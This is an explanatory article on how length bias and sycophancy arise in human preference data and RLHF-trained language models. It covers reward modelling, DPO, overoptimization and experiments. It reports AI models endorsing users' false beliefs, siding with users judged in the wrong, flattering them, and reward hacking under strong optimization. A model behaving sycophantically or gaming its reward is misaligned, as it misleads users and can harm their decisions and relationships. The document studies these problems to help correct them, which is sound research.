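# Length bias and sycophancy as identifiable directions in human preference data

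## What does it mean to say that preference data has a direction?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. It comes after pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text, and usually after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers that people have written. Developers rely on comparisons because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert explains in the introductory book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

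Models trained on human preference data tend to write longer answers than the question needs and to agree with the user more than the facts warrant. Length bias is a preference for longer answers over shorter ones of equal quality, though an overcorrected system can have the opposite bias. Sycophancy means endorsing the user's stated or implied view when accuracy or sound judgement calls for correction, though some authors also count flattery and emotional validation. If the people who compare answers slightly favor length and agreement, a model that learns from their choices may learn the same preferences. Researchers often describe such a preference as a direction, but the word can refer to a pattern in the labels, a pattern in the scores that a model learns from those labels, or a line through a network's internal states.

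### From one comparison to a trained model

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) follow one comparison from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. The question was who the president of South Africa is. Flan-T5-XXL replied "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 correctly named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that it is good to check a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. It was more accurate, but also longer and more cautious, and the label records only that the rater preferred it.

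Researchers call a collection of such records preference data. Raters often mark how strongly they prefer an answer on a five- or eight-point scale, but according to Lambert, developers commonly reduce the mark to a win or loss before training. A winning answer only has to be better than the one beside it, so both may be wrong.

The next step turns wins into scores. A reward model is usually a pretrained language model with a new output layer that produces a single number, r(x, y), for an answer y to a prompt x. To fit it, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

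P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give even odds. A lead of one point gives A a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)). Because the formula uses only differences between scores, adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a reward of 3.2 can be interpreted only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

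Developers then train the language model, which the literature calls the policy: a probability distribution π(y | x) over the answers to a prompt. If they simply maximized the reward, the policy could drift toward odd texts that the reward model happens to score highly. The usual objective therefore charges for distance from the starting model π₀:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀).

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β is the optimization strength. (Notation varies. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write β where 1/β stands here, so in their formulas a larger β means a weaker push.) The objective has an exact solution:

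π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(β r(x, y)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. For each point of reward between two answers, training multiplies the odds of the better-scored one by e^β. That factor is about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 148 when β is 5. In practice developers approximate the solution with algorithms such as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which changes the policy in small steps.

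A reward model can also shape answers without further training. In best-of-N sampling, the system draws N answers from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest reward, so N controls the divergence, as β does in training. The divergence is easy to compute as log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. However, it is a poor measure for comparing best-of-N with reinforcement learning. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that reinforcement learning produced far more divergence than best-of-N for a comparable gain in reward.

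Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solved the equation for the best policy backwards, to express the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = (1/β) · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + (1/β) · log Z(x).

The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when Bradley-Terry subtracts one reward from the other. The probability of each human choice then depends only on the policy and its starting point, so developers can fit the policy directly to the labels. The reward is still implicit in how much more probable each answer has become, and a bias in the labels can enter a DPO-trained model through this implicit reward.

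### Labels, rewards and activations

A direction in the labels is a coefficient in a regression. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, among them truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then predicted the human choice from those features:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃).

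Each φ is +1, 0 or −1, depending on how the two answers compare on that feature, and each α measures the effect of that feature on the preference while the others stay the same. Matching the user's beliefs and being truthful both had positive effects. The formula is again the Bradley-Terry model, with the difference in reward written as a sum of named features. Liu and colleagues show that fitting any reward that is linear in its features is exactly a logistic regression on feature differences.

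A direction in the reward, or reward tilt, is the mean reward of answers that have a feature minus the mean reward of answers to the same prompt that lack it. Unlike a regression coefficient, this difference includes the effects of anything correlated with the feature. If a model's longer answers are also more accurate, a reward model that rewards accuracy but not length will still show a tilt toward length. Researchers who want to measure the effect of length alone construct counterfactual pairs, which are two answers that differ, as nearly as possible, only in length.

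Before a reward model produces its score, it represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers called activations, 4,096 of them in a network the size of LLaMA 7B. A direction is a vector in the space of these activations. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) looked for a vector that separates verbose correct answers from concise correct answers to the same question. A reward model may represent length along such a vector without using it in the score. If the output layer computes the reward as a weighted sum η · h of the activations h, then adding a vector p to h changes the reward by η · p, which can be zero.

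The three can also differ in sign. Fein and colleagues tested several recent reward models whose developers had curated the training data against verbosity, and those models gave verbose answers lower scores even when the answers were correct. Any single number for a reward model's reliance on length depends on which answers the researcher used to measure it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reward Bias Substitution* that this number can change once training has led the policy to produce a different kind of answer.

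### When a feature helps and when it misleads

Suppose a user writes, "Water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains, so my pasta will cook faster up there, won't it?" The pasta will take longer because the boiling water is cooler. A model has three possible replies. The first corrects the user in one sentence. The second gives the same correction and pads it with two paragraphs on the history of the barometer. The third agrees with the user and says that dinner will be ready sooner because the pot boils sooner.

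The padded answer is longer than the agreeable one and also correct, but its extra length over the concise answer only adds material about the barometer. Agreeing with the user is misleading on this prompt, but it would have been right if the user had asked whether pasta takes *longer* in the mountains. Across many ordinary questions, longer answers often do explain more and users are often right, so a reward model that credits both features may predict good answers rather well. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) raises the possibility that labels in real datasets can favour agreement because the users' claims were valid, and still teach a model a broader association between agreement and reward.

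Researchers call a feature spurious when it correlates with a label but doesn't affect it. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) used a toy grammar to show that changing a feature can leave the label the same even though the two correlate, and can change the label even though they don't. Correlation alone therefore cannot identify the harmful cases, and he concluded that domain knowledge is needed. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) separates features with no real influence on the label from features the label depends on, and argues that the second kind is more common in language tasks. A model that ignored features of the second kind entirely would also be making a mistake.

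Under Lamparth and colleagues' strict definition, a feature is spurious if the expected true reward, given the prompt and the other features, does not vary with it. But they add that whether a feature is spurious depends on the particular set of answers, and that length can count as relevant wherever it correlates with quality. In practice, spuriousness is a matter of degree. Adding detail improves an explanation only up to a point, yet a single coefficient for length has to cover the detail that helps and the detail that doesn't.

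### Four quantities that can move separately

Four quantities matter when someone claims to have measured or fixed a bias. The label tilt is how strongly raters' choices favour a feature, and the reward tilt is how strongly the learned score favours it. Behaviour is how often the trained model's answers show the feature, and harm is the resulting loss of accuracy or damage to users. Any of these can change without changing the next. For instance, a model may agree more often with users who are right, which does no harm.

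The pasta question shows how a correction can go wrong. Suppose an answer earns 1 point for being correct, 0.5 for being long, and 1.2 for agreeing with the user. These preferences are mild, because under Bradley-Terry raters would choose the agreeable wrong answer over the concise correct one 55% of the time. The starting model gives the three answers with the probabilities in the table. We train it at β = 5, first with the full reward and then with the length bonus removed.

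| Answer | Starting share | Full reward | Share after training | Reward without length bonus | Share after training on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise, correct | 50% | 1.0 | 10.6% | 1.0 | 37.2% |
| Padded, correct | 30% | 1.5 | 77.8% | 1.0 | 22.3% |
| Agreeable, wrong | 20% | 1.2 | 11.6% | 1.2 | 40.5% |

After the correction, the reward no longer favours padding, and the padded answer falls from 78% of replies to 22%. But wrong answers rise from 12% to 41%, because the bonus for length had been limiting the effect of the bonus for agreement.

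The numbers are made up, but Lamparth and colleagues observed the same pattern in a real model. They trained a small Llama model with a penalty on length, and its answers grew shorter, as intended. The answers also became more confident in tone, and accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell, while scores on a multiple-choice test stayed the same. The same training without the penalty did not change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty was the cause. This outcome is called bias substitution, and a researcher who measured only length would have missed it.

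### What the reward favours, or how hard training pushes

Researchers explain failures of this kind in two ways. One explanation attributes them mainly to what the reward favours. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) write that optimization pressure "can amplify but does not create these biases", and derive conditions under which it amplifies them. In their experiment, they sorted prompts by whether a reward model scored agreeing with a false belief above correcting it, then applied best-of-N. As N grew, sycophantic answers became more frequent on prompts where the model scored agreement higher and less frequent on prompts where it scored correction higher.

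The other account emphasizes how strongly training optimizes against the reward model. In an experiment by Gao and colleagues, a large "gold" reward model replaced human judgement and labelled the pairs used to train smaller reward models. As optimization against a smaller model increased, the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-N, the curve followed d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are fitted constants, so the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b). No human rater had introduced a bias, since the gold model labelled every pair by its own score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise attributes overoptimization to too much optimization pressure. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a reward ranks two common answers correctly but gives its top score to a poor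 answer with a starting probability of 2%. Strong optimization can make that poor answer the most common one, while weak optimization barely changes its probability.

Some of the evidence for each account also supports the other. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on more data did less damage, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, likewise link the reward's accuracy to the amount of preference data. This suggests that the reward's errors matter as well as how hard it is optimized. There is also a mathematical reason to think so. If a learned reward were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a higher score would always raise the true reward on average, though by less than the score rose. Because the gold score fell, Gao and colleagues concluded that the errors must have had some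 other form. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) combines the two accounts, attributing the danger to an erroneous reward together with an optimizer capable of exploiting the error.

Reward, r, and optimization strength, β, are hard to separate because they appear in the equation for the trained policy only as the product β · r, so doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. Between two given answers, the reward alone determines which one gains, and β scales the gain. Between two groups of answers, β can also affect which group gains. Shapira and colleagues note that as β grows, a few very high-scoring answers can dominate their group's average and reverse the drift.

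The accounts predict different results from repairs. If what the reward favours determines whether training fails, removing a tilt without changing β should remove the failure that came with it. If the strength of the push determines it, even a corrected reward should fail once β is large enough, because of whatever error remains. Stopping training earlier should then help even when nobody has identified the tilt.

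## How strongly do people prefer long and agreeable answers?

Raters favour answers that agree with the user, but only by a few percentage points when the answers are otherwise alike. Their preference for length is harder to measure because longer answers usually differ from shorter ones in other ways. In one experiment, researchers lengthened answers while trying to change nothing else, and people mostly chose the shorter version.

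### What the winning answers have in common

Sharma and colleagues took the 15,000 comparisons for their regression from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's public hh-rlhf dataset, in which raters chatted with a model and chose between two possible replies. The researchers asked Anthropic's Claude 2 to suggest features that might explain the choices, then merged those that overlapped. For each pair of replies, GPT-4 answered one question per feature, such as which reply made better use of references.

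Two of the questions concerned agreement. One was about which reply better matched the preferences, biases and beliefs the user had stated, and the other was about those the user had implied. The researchers could not reliably separate the two effects in the regression, so they reported a combined one. This measure of agreement includes replies that are not sycophantic, such as a meatless recipe for a vegetarian. It also leaves out some sycophantic behavior, such as a model giving up its stated answer when the user objects. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that this behavior was largely absent from base models but present in every post-trained checkpoint they examined.

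The regression was Bayesian, which means that it combined an initial assumption about each coefficient with the data. The assumption was a Laplace distribution centred on zero with a scale of 0.01, under which each feature's effect was probably tiny and as likely to be negative as positive. Using about two dozen features with plain names, the regression predicted the rater's choice in 71.3% of the comparisons held back from the fitting. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, was right about 72% of the time.

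No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about six percentage points, so a reply that matched the user's views and was otherwise equal would win at most about 56% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry formula, that is a lead of 0.24 points, a fifth of the 1.2 points assumed for agreement in the pasta example. Truthfulness also raised the chance of winning. To check stability, Sharma and colleagues refitted the regression on six subsets of the data, each omitting a different sixth, and again with individual features left out. Agreement was consistently among the strongest predictors, though an authoritative tone was stronger in some runs.

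The regression holds truthfulness constant only as well as GPT-4 could judge it. Since users are often right, some of the effect of truth could be counted as an effect of agreement wherever GPT-4 failed to notice that one reply was more truthful. The list included a question about conciseness but no word count, so the regression doesn't directly estimate the effect of length.

### Why a rater sides with a mistaken user

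A rater may prefer an answer that endorses a user's false belief over one that corrects it for either of two reasons, and the label is the same in both cases. The rater may know the belief is false but find the correction rude, or may share the belief and think the correction is an error.

The regression includes politeness, friendliness and empathy as separate features, which makes it less likely that courtesy explains the result. It does much less to rule out the possibility that raters share the user's mistakes. In hh-rlhf the rater is also the user, so the rater holds any false belief that the user sincerely holds.

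Sharma and colleagues tested raters who were not themselves the user in the conversation. They wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions and asks for a comment. Raters compared a reply that corrected the user and explained why with one that agreed as convincingly as possible. To produce the agreeing reply, the researchers generated 4,096 candidates for each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Five crowd-workers judged each pair without access to the internet. The researchers grouped the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty, based on the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. "Climate change is a hoax" was among the easiest, while the belief that the seeds are the spiciest part of a chili pepper was near the hard end.

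The crowd-workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. More likely than not, this is because raters shared some of the harder misconceptions, though a persuasive reply may also have won over raters who had no view beforehand. The pleasure of being agreed with cannot explain the decline, because the raters had no stake in the user's opinion. Courtesy doesn't explain it well either, since correcting someone about chili peppers is no ruder than correcting them about the climate. The agreeing replies were far more polished than typical replies, and the researchers call the dataset a proof of concept, in which a few of the supposed misconceptions may be true.

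The explanation matters for how developers collect labels. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book, Lambert credits John Schulman with asking whether the person who writes a prompt should also label the answers. If someone else labelled them, the pleasure of being agreed with would no longer affect the labels, but common misconceptions still would. Using a separate labeller is also impractical for long conversations, because the user has to wait for the chosen reply before continuing.

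Collecting more votes per pair can also either weaken or strengthen the preference for agreeable replies. Suppose 30% of raters share the user's misconception, and every rater picks the reply they believe to be true 90% of the time. The reply that agrees with the user then gets 34% of individual votes but wins a majority of five votes only 22% of the time. If 60% of raters share the misconception, that reply gets 58% of individual votes and wins a majority of five 65% of the time.

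### When people rate advice about their own lives

Outside labelling tasks, the people who rate an assistant are often those it has just advised. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied what such people think of an assistant that takes their side. They define sycophancy broadly to include affirming a person's actions and self-image, even where no factual claim is at issue. The 11 models they tested affirmed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

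The researchers then ran two preregistered experiments. In one, 804 people imagined they had written such a post and read a single AI reply that sided either with them or with the community. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The model had hidden instructions to treat the participant's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

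| Effect of the AI taking the participant's side | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the response | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

The replies that people rated higher also left them less inclined to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing or changing their own behaviour, so a developer who trained on these ratings would be rewarding the harmful replies. In the experiment with imagined conflicts, a warm, chatty tone did not change how people judged the conflict. Participants did not seem to notice the one-sidedness either. They called the AI objective or fair about equally often in both conditions, so telling raters to reward objectivity may not be enough.

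The size of these effects depends on an unusual comparison. In the live experiment, the sycophantic model was compared with one instructed to treat the participant's behaviour as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Most people would rate that poorly, and we can't tell from the experiment how they would have rated a balanced reply. Each participant saw only one kind of reply, so the 9% is a difference in average ratings and does not translate directly into a win rate. Harm was measured by the intentions people stated just after the conversation, and nobody checked whether they later apologized.

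### Length and formatting in public datasets

Two obvious measures of a preference for length are how often the longer answer wins and how much longer the winners are on average. Neither separates length from whatever else longer answers contain, and both describe mainly research datasets. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

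Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, looked for features other than length that predict which answer a rater chooses. They learned these features from the data, whereas Sharma and colleagues started from a list. They turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to rebuild these differences from 32 features, about four of which are active for any given pair. GPT-5 read five pairs in which a feature was strong and described how the answers differed, and the researchers kept only descriptions that also fit other pairs. Finally, they fitted a logistic regression of the rater's choice on each feature, controlling for the difference in word count.

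They applied the method to seven datasets, leaving out questions with an objectively correct answer, such as those in mathematics and coding. When they dropped the control for word count, features resembling length appeared among the predictors of preference, as expected if the labels favour longer answers.

Formatting strongly affected preferences even when answers were equally long. In data from LMArena, a website where visitors compare anonymous models, headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's win rate by 19 percentage points. In Community Alignment, a dataset built to cover a wide range of values, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered the win rate by 48 points. Each figure is the difference between an answer's win rate when it has the feature and its win rate when the other answer has it, so a feature that raises the win rate from 50% to 56% would count as 12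 points. Because headings and lists tend to come with longer answers, a researcher who counts only words could mistake a preference for formatting for a preference for length. However, an estimated 18% of Community Alignment's annotators preferred paragraphs.

Preferences related to agreement differed between datasets and were sometimes opposite. Community Alignment's annotators favoured, by 12 points, optimistic answers that left out criticism, while Reddit users favoured answers that were critical and stressed bad consequences. Raters in hh-rlhf disfavoured, by 14 points, replies that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question. They may have wanted useful answers, but a model trained on their choices could learn not to express uncertainty. Developers commonly mix several such datasets, and a coefficient from any single one is poor evidence about people in general.

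A dataset can also reveal a preference for a quality only if its answers differ in that quality. If the answers were all about equally long, the labels would show no preference for length, however much the raters liked long answers. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment prompted a single model for answers with diverse values, so its answers differ more in substance.

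Even a strong pattern in the labels may not reflect what raters value. In Community Alignment, answers that mentioned environmental sustainability did 34 points worse, although 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the questions. A reward model trained on these labels could give lower scores to answers that mention sustainability even when it is relevant.

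They also showed that changing selected labels can repair a specific fault in a reward model. Voters on LMArena strongly disliked refusals, often choosing an unsafe answer over a correct refusal. The researchers reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the changed data. Accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and scores on other tests did not change noticeably. They did not try the same repair for length or agreement. Their features also miss much of what drives preferences. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the features scored 0.672 at predicting choices, compared with 0.766 for a reward model.

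### Changing one feature at a time

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used counterfactual pairs to find out what people think of extra words themselves, which controlling for word count doesn't show. The study covered five features: length, structure (mainly the use of lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add it, then rewrote the new version to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other so that any quirks of GPT-4o's editing would appear in both. For length, GPT-4o was told to make the answer longer and change nothing else.

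The test used 100 questions per feature. The sycophancy questions expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", and the rewrite validated the user's perspective and mirrored their language. Such a rewrite is closer to flattery than to endorsing a factual error. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Paid participants from an online platform judged four of the features, and the authors judged vagueness because those questions required expert knowledge.

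The researchers compared these judgements with the choices of four open reward models and three commercial language models acting as judges. They report skew, which is how often a judge prefers the version with more of the feature, and miscalibration, which is how often a model's choice differs from the human majority's. Two judges with the same skew can still disagree often if they prefer that version on different questions.

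On average, the reward models chose the version with the added feature more than 60% of the time, and they disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. They chose the longer answer 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. They chose the answer with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. The reward models chose the structured answer 89.5% of the time, but people liked structure about as much, so the models disagreed with the human majority on only 12.6% of those pairs.

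Sycophancy produced a different pattern. People chose the more agreeable answer about half the time, and the reward models chose it slightly less often. The two disagreed on 40.6% of pairs, but the reward models' errors did not generally favor the more agreeable answer. The commercial models used as judges did favor it, choosing it in roughly 75% to 85% of cases. This is a concern because, as Lambert reports, many teams use feedback from AI models in place of human labels.

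The majority vote of human raters is an unreliable standard for length and sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues scored agreement among raters as 1 for a unanimous vote and 2/3 for a split of two to one, so the lowest possible average is 67%. Length scored 71.9% and sycophancy 74.1%, which implies that raters were unanimous on only about 16% and 22% of pairs. Three raters choosing at random between two answers would be unanimous 25% of the time, although the option of declaring a tie makes unanimity rarer. Some of the models' apparent error on these features must come from inconsistency among the raters.

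### Did the reward models learn these tastes from people?

Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated on average at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. This seems to count against the claim that reward models copy a human preference, because people slightly disliked these features on average.

Bharadwaj and colleagues favour the explanation that the models learned from natural answers, in which the features come mixed with other qualities. All four reward models were trained on the Skywork dataset. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from it, when only one answer contained jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time. Jargon in a natural answer often comes with expertise, but the rewrites added only the jargon, and people rejected them. A reward model that had learned to credit jargon would still credit it. In the same sample, when only one answer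 was structured, it won 65.5% of the time, and people still liked structure when it was added on its own.

This explanation works less well for length. The correlation between length and human choices was about the same in the training sample as in the rewritten pairs, where people preferred the shorter answer, so the training labels show no obvious preference for length that the models could have learned. One possible reason is that Skywork includes OffsetBias, a dataset meant to counteract biases in automatic judges. The models may have acquired their bias toward length from the language models they were built on, or from another feature that accompanies length, such as lists. The experiment does not distinguish these possibilities.

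The results are consistent with people rewarding length for the qualities that usually come with it. They count against the simpler explanation that people enjoy padding and reward models imitate them. They also show that a reward model's bias can be larger than the labels would suggest.

### Retraining on rewritten answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models with new training pairs. They took pairs in which neither answer showed a feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the losing answer, and kept the original winner as the winner. They trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, in some cases adding examples from natural conversations.

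On average, miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The changes differed widely between features. The table gives them in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
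| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Retraining reduced the reward models' preference for long answers, but there is no clear evidence that it made their choices match people's more often. For sycophancy, neither the change in preference for agreeable answers nor the change in how often the models' choices matched people's is distinguishable from zero. The models already chose agreeable answers less often than people did, and the estimates suggest that retraining widened this gap slightly.

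The new pairs are likely to cause overcorrection because each one adds the feature to an answer that had already lost, which teaches the model to associate the feature with losing answers. Teaching the model to ignore the feature would require pairs in which it appears equally often in winning and losing answers. Combining the new pairs for length, jargon and vagueness in a single training run gave similar results. The models then chose the longer answer 45.2% of the time, still more often than the 33.7% observed in people, and RewardBench scores fell by about 0.9%.

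## How does a small tilt in the labels change a trained model?

In the hh-rlhf labels, agreeing with the user raised a reply's chance of winning by at most about six percentage points. Training can turn an advantage of that size into a much larger change in behaviour. Six percentage points corresponds to a reward 0.24 points higher for agreement. If a model starts out endorsing a false belief 30% of the time, that difference in reward raises the rate to 35% at β = 1 and to 53% at β = 4. In a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Shapira and colleagues worked out when such growth happens by connecting the reward to the trained model's behaviour, and then the labels to the reward.

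### From the reward to behaviour

Take a prompt x in which the user states a false belief. Let A(x, y) equal 1 if the answer y endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. Sycophancy on this prompt is then the probability that A = 1. The theory assumes that training reaches the exact optimum of the usual objective, where each answer's probability is its starting probability times e^(βr), rescaled so that the total is one. Real training only comes close. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves that any other policy falls short of the maximum objective value by 1/β times its KL divergence from the optimal policy. A run that ends 0.1 below the maximum therefore has a KL divergence of 0.1 at β = 1 but 0.4 at β = 4, so the same shortfall allows larger errors in the theory's predictions when optimization is strong.

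Now let g(x, y) be any bounded numerical feature of an answer. Write E₀ for an average over the starting model's answers to the prompt. After training, the average of g is E₀[g · e^(βr)] / Z(x), where Z(x) = E₀[e^(βr)]. Subtracting the starting average gives the change:

E[g] after training − E₀[g] = Cov₀(g, e^(βr)) / Z(x).

The covariance is positive if, among the starting model's answers, those with more of the feature tend to have higher values of e^(βr). Answers the starting model never gives have no effect, whatever their reward.

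For a yes-or-no feature such as A, the result takes a simpler form. Let p be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with the user, m₁ the average of e^(βr) among those answers, and m₀ the average among the corrections. Then

odds of agreement after training = [p / (1 − p)] · (m₁ / m₀).

Agreement becomes more common if m₁ is larger than m₀, and less common if it is smaller. When β is small, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so comparing the two exponential averages amounts to comparing the average rewards themselves. The change in the probability of agreement is then roughly

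β · p(1 − p) · Δ,

where Δ is the reward tilt toward agreement on that prompt.

Because of the factor p(1 − p), a tilt initially has the largest effect on a model that agrees half the time. The factor is 0.25 for that model, 0.21 for one that agrees 30% of the time and about 0.01 for one that agrees 1% of the time. Shapira and colleagues show that the covariance rule also applies at every later value of β, with the current model's answers in place of the starting model's. A model that rarely agrees at first can therefore change slowly, then faster as agreement becomes more common.

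### The same tilt at two strengths

Suppose all agreeing answers to a prompt have one reward and all corrections have another, and the starting model gives an agreeing answer 30% of the time. Raters prefer the agreeing answer to a correction in 62% of comparisons, so under Bradley-Terry the reward gap is log(0.62/0.38), or about 0.5. The table shows the probability of agreement for this gap, for the same gap reversed, and for a reward that subtracts 0.5 from every agreeing answer.

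| Reward gap | Before training | β = 1 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in favour of agreement | 30% | 41% | 76% |
| 0.5 in favour of correction | 30% | 21% | 5.5% |
| 0.5 in favour of agreement, minus a penalty of 0.5 | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The tilt determines whether agreement rises or falls, and β determines by how much. Raising β increases agreement under the first reward but nearly eliminates it under the second, so a developer who trained only with the first might wrongly conclude that strong optimization causes sycophancy. Lowering β would limit the increase under the first reward, but it would also weaken everything useful the model learns from that reward. The penalty removes the drift in agreement at either optimization strength.

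### From the labels to the reward

The step from 62% to a gap of 0.5 is easy in this example because every agreeing answer is as good as every other. In general, some agreeing answers beat some corrections easily and lose badly to others. Shapira and colleagues summarize the labels with a statistic on mixed pairs, meaning pairs of one agreeing answer and one correction:

B(x) = average over mixed pairs of log[P / (1 − P)],

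where P is the probability that raters choose the agreeing answer. If raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the reward model has unlimited data and flexibility, then B(x) equals the reward tilt Δ exactly. The training loss is lowest when the reward model predicts the right probability for every pair. For that, each difference in reward must equal the log-odds of the corresponding choice, and averaging those differences over mixed pairs gives Δ.

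B(x) describes the labels for one prompt, so balancing a dataset by topic doesn't remove the bias. Raters could favour the agreeing answer both when one user praises rent control and when another condemns it. The data would then contain both opinions in equal numbers, but a reward model could still learn to score agreement higher.

B(x) also differs from a win rate. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat corrections 65% of the time, and the other 10% are so badly written that they win only 0.1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 58.5% of mixed pairs. The log-odds are +0.62 for the first group and −6.9 for the second, so the average is −0.13. Weak optimization against this reward would make the model slightly less sycophantic, even though raters usually prefer agreement. An auditor who reports only how often the agreeing answer wins could therefore get the direction of the drift wrong.

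The exact link also fails when no set of scores can reproduce the raters' choices. Shapira and colleagues constructed a case with two agreeing answers and two corrections in which the choices form a cycle. One agreeing answer beats the second correction 98% of the time, that correction beats the first correction 94% of the time, and the first correction beats the agreeing answer 64% of the time. This could happen if raters judged some pairs on accuracy and others on tone. The labels favour agreement (B(x) is about 0.32), but the best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward favours correction by about 0.07.

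They also proved how large the misfit may be before the sign is in doubt. If ε is the reward model's average error in predicting choices on mixed pairs, and all the actual and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, then

Δ ≥ B(x) − ε / [δ(1 − δ)].

If the probabilities are between 10% and 90%, the theorem guarantees a tilt toward agreement for the 62% preference in the worked example as long as the average error is below 4.4 percentage points. For a preference of 56%, the limit is about 2.2 points. With a larger error, the model may still tilt toward agreement, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. For the mild preferences that researchers have measured in real labels, the guarantee therefore requires a small average error.

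### Raters who write their own prompts

If raters favour answers that agree with the user largely because they share the user's mistakes, the bias should be largest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that labelling by the prompt's writer produces more sycophantic rewards and models than labelling by other people.

Who labels the answers could determine whether training raises or lowers agreement with a user's false belief. Suppose again that every rater picks the answer they believe to be true 90% of the time. If the user who holds the false belief labels the answers, the agreeing answer wins 90% of mixed pairs and B(x) is 2.2. If the labels come from other people, 30% of whom share the belief, it wins 34% and B(x) is −0.66. Starting from 30% agreement, training at β = 1 raises agreement to 79% in the first case and lowers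 it to 18% in the second. This calculation leaves out courtesy and assumes that users sincerely believe what they write.

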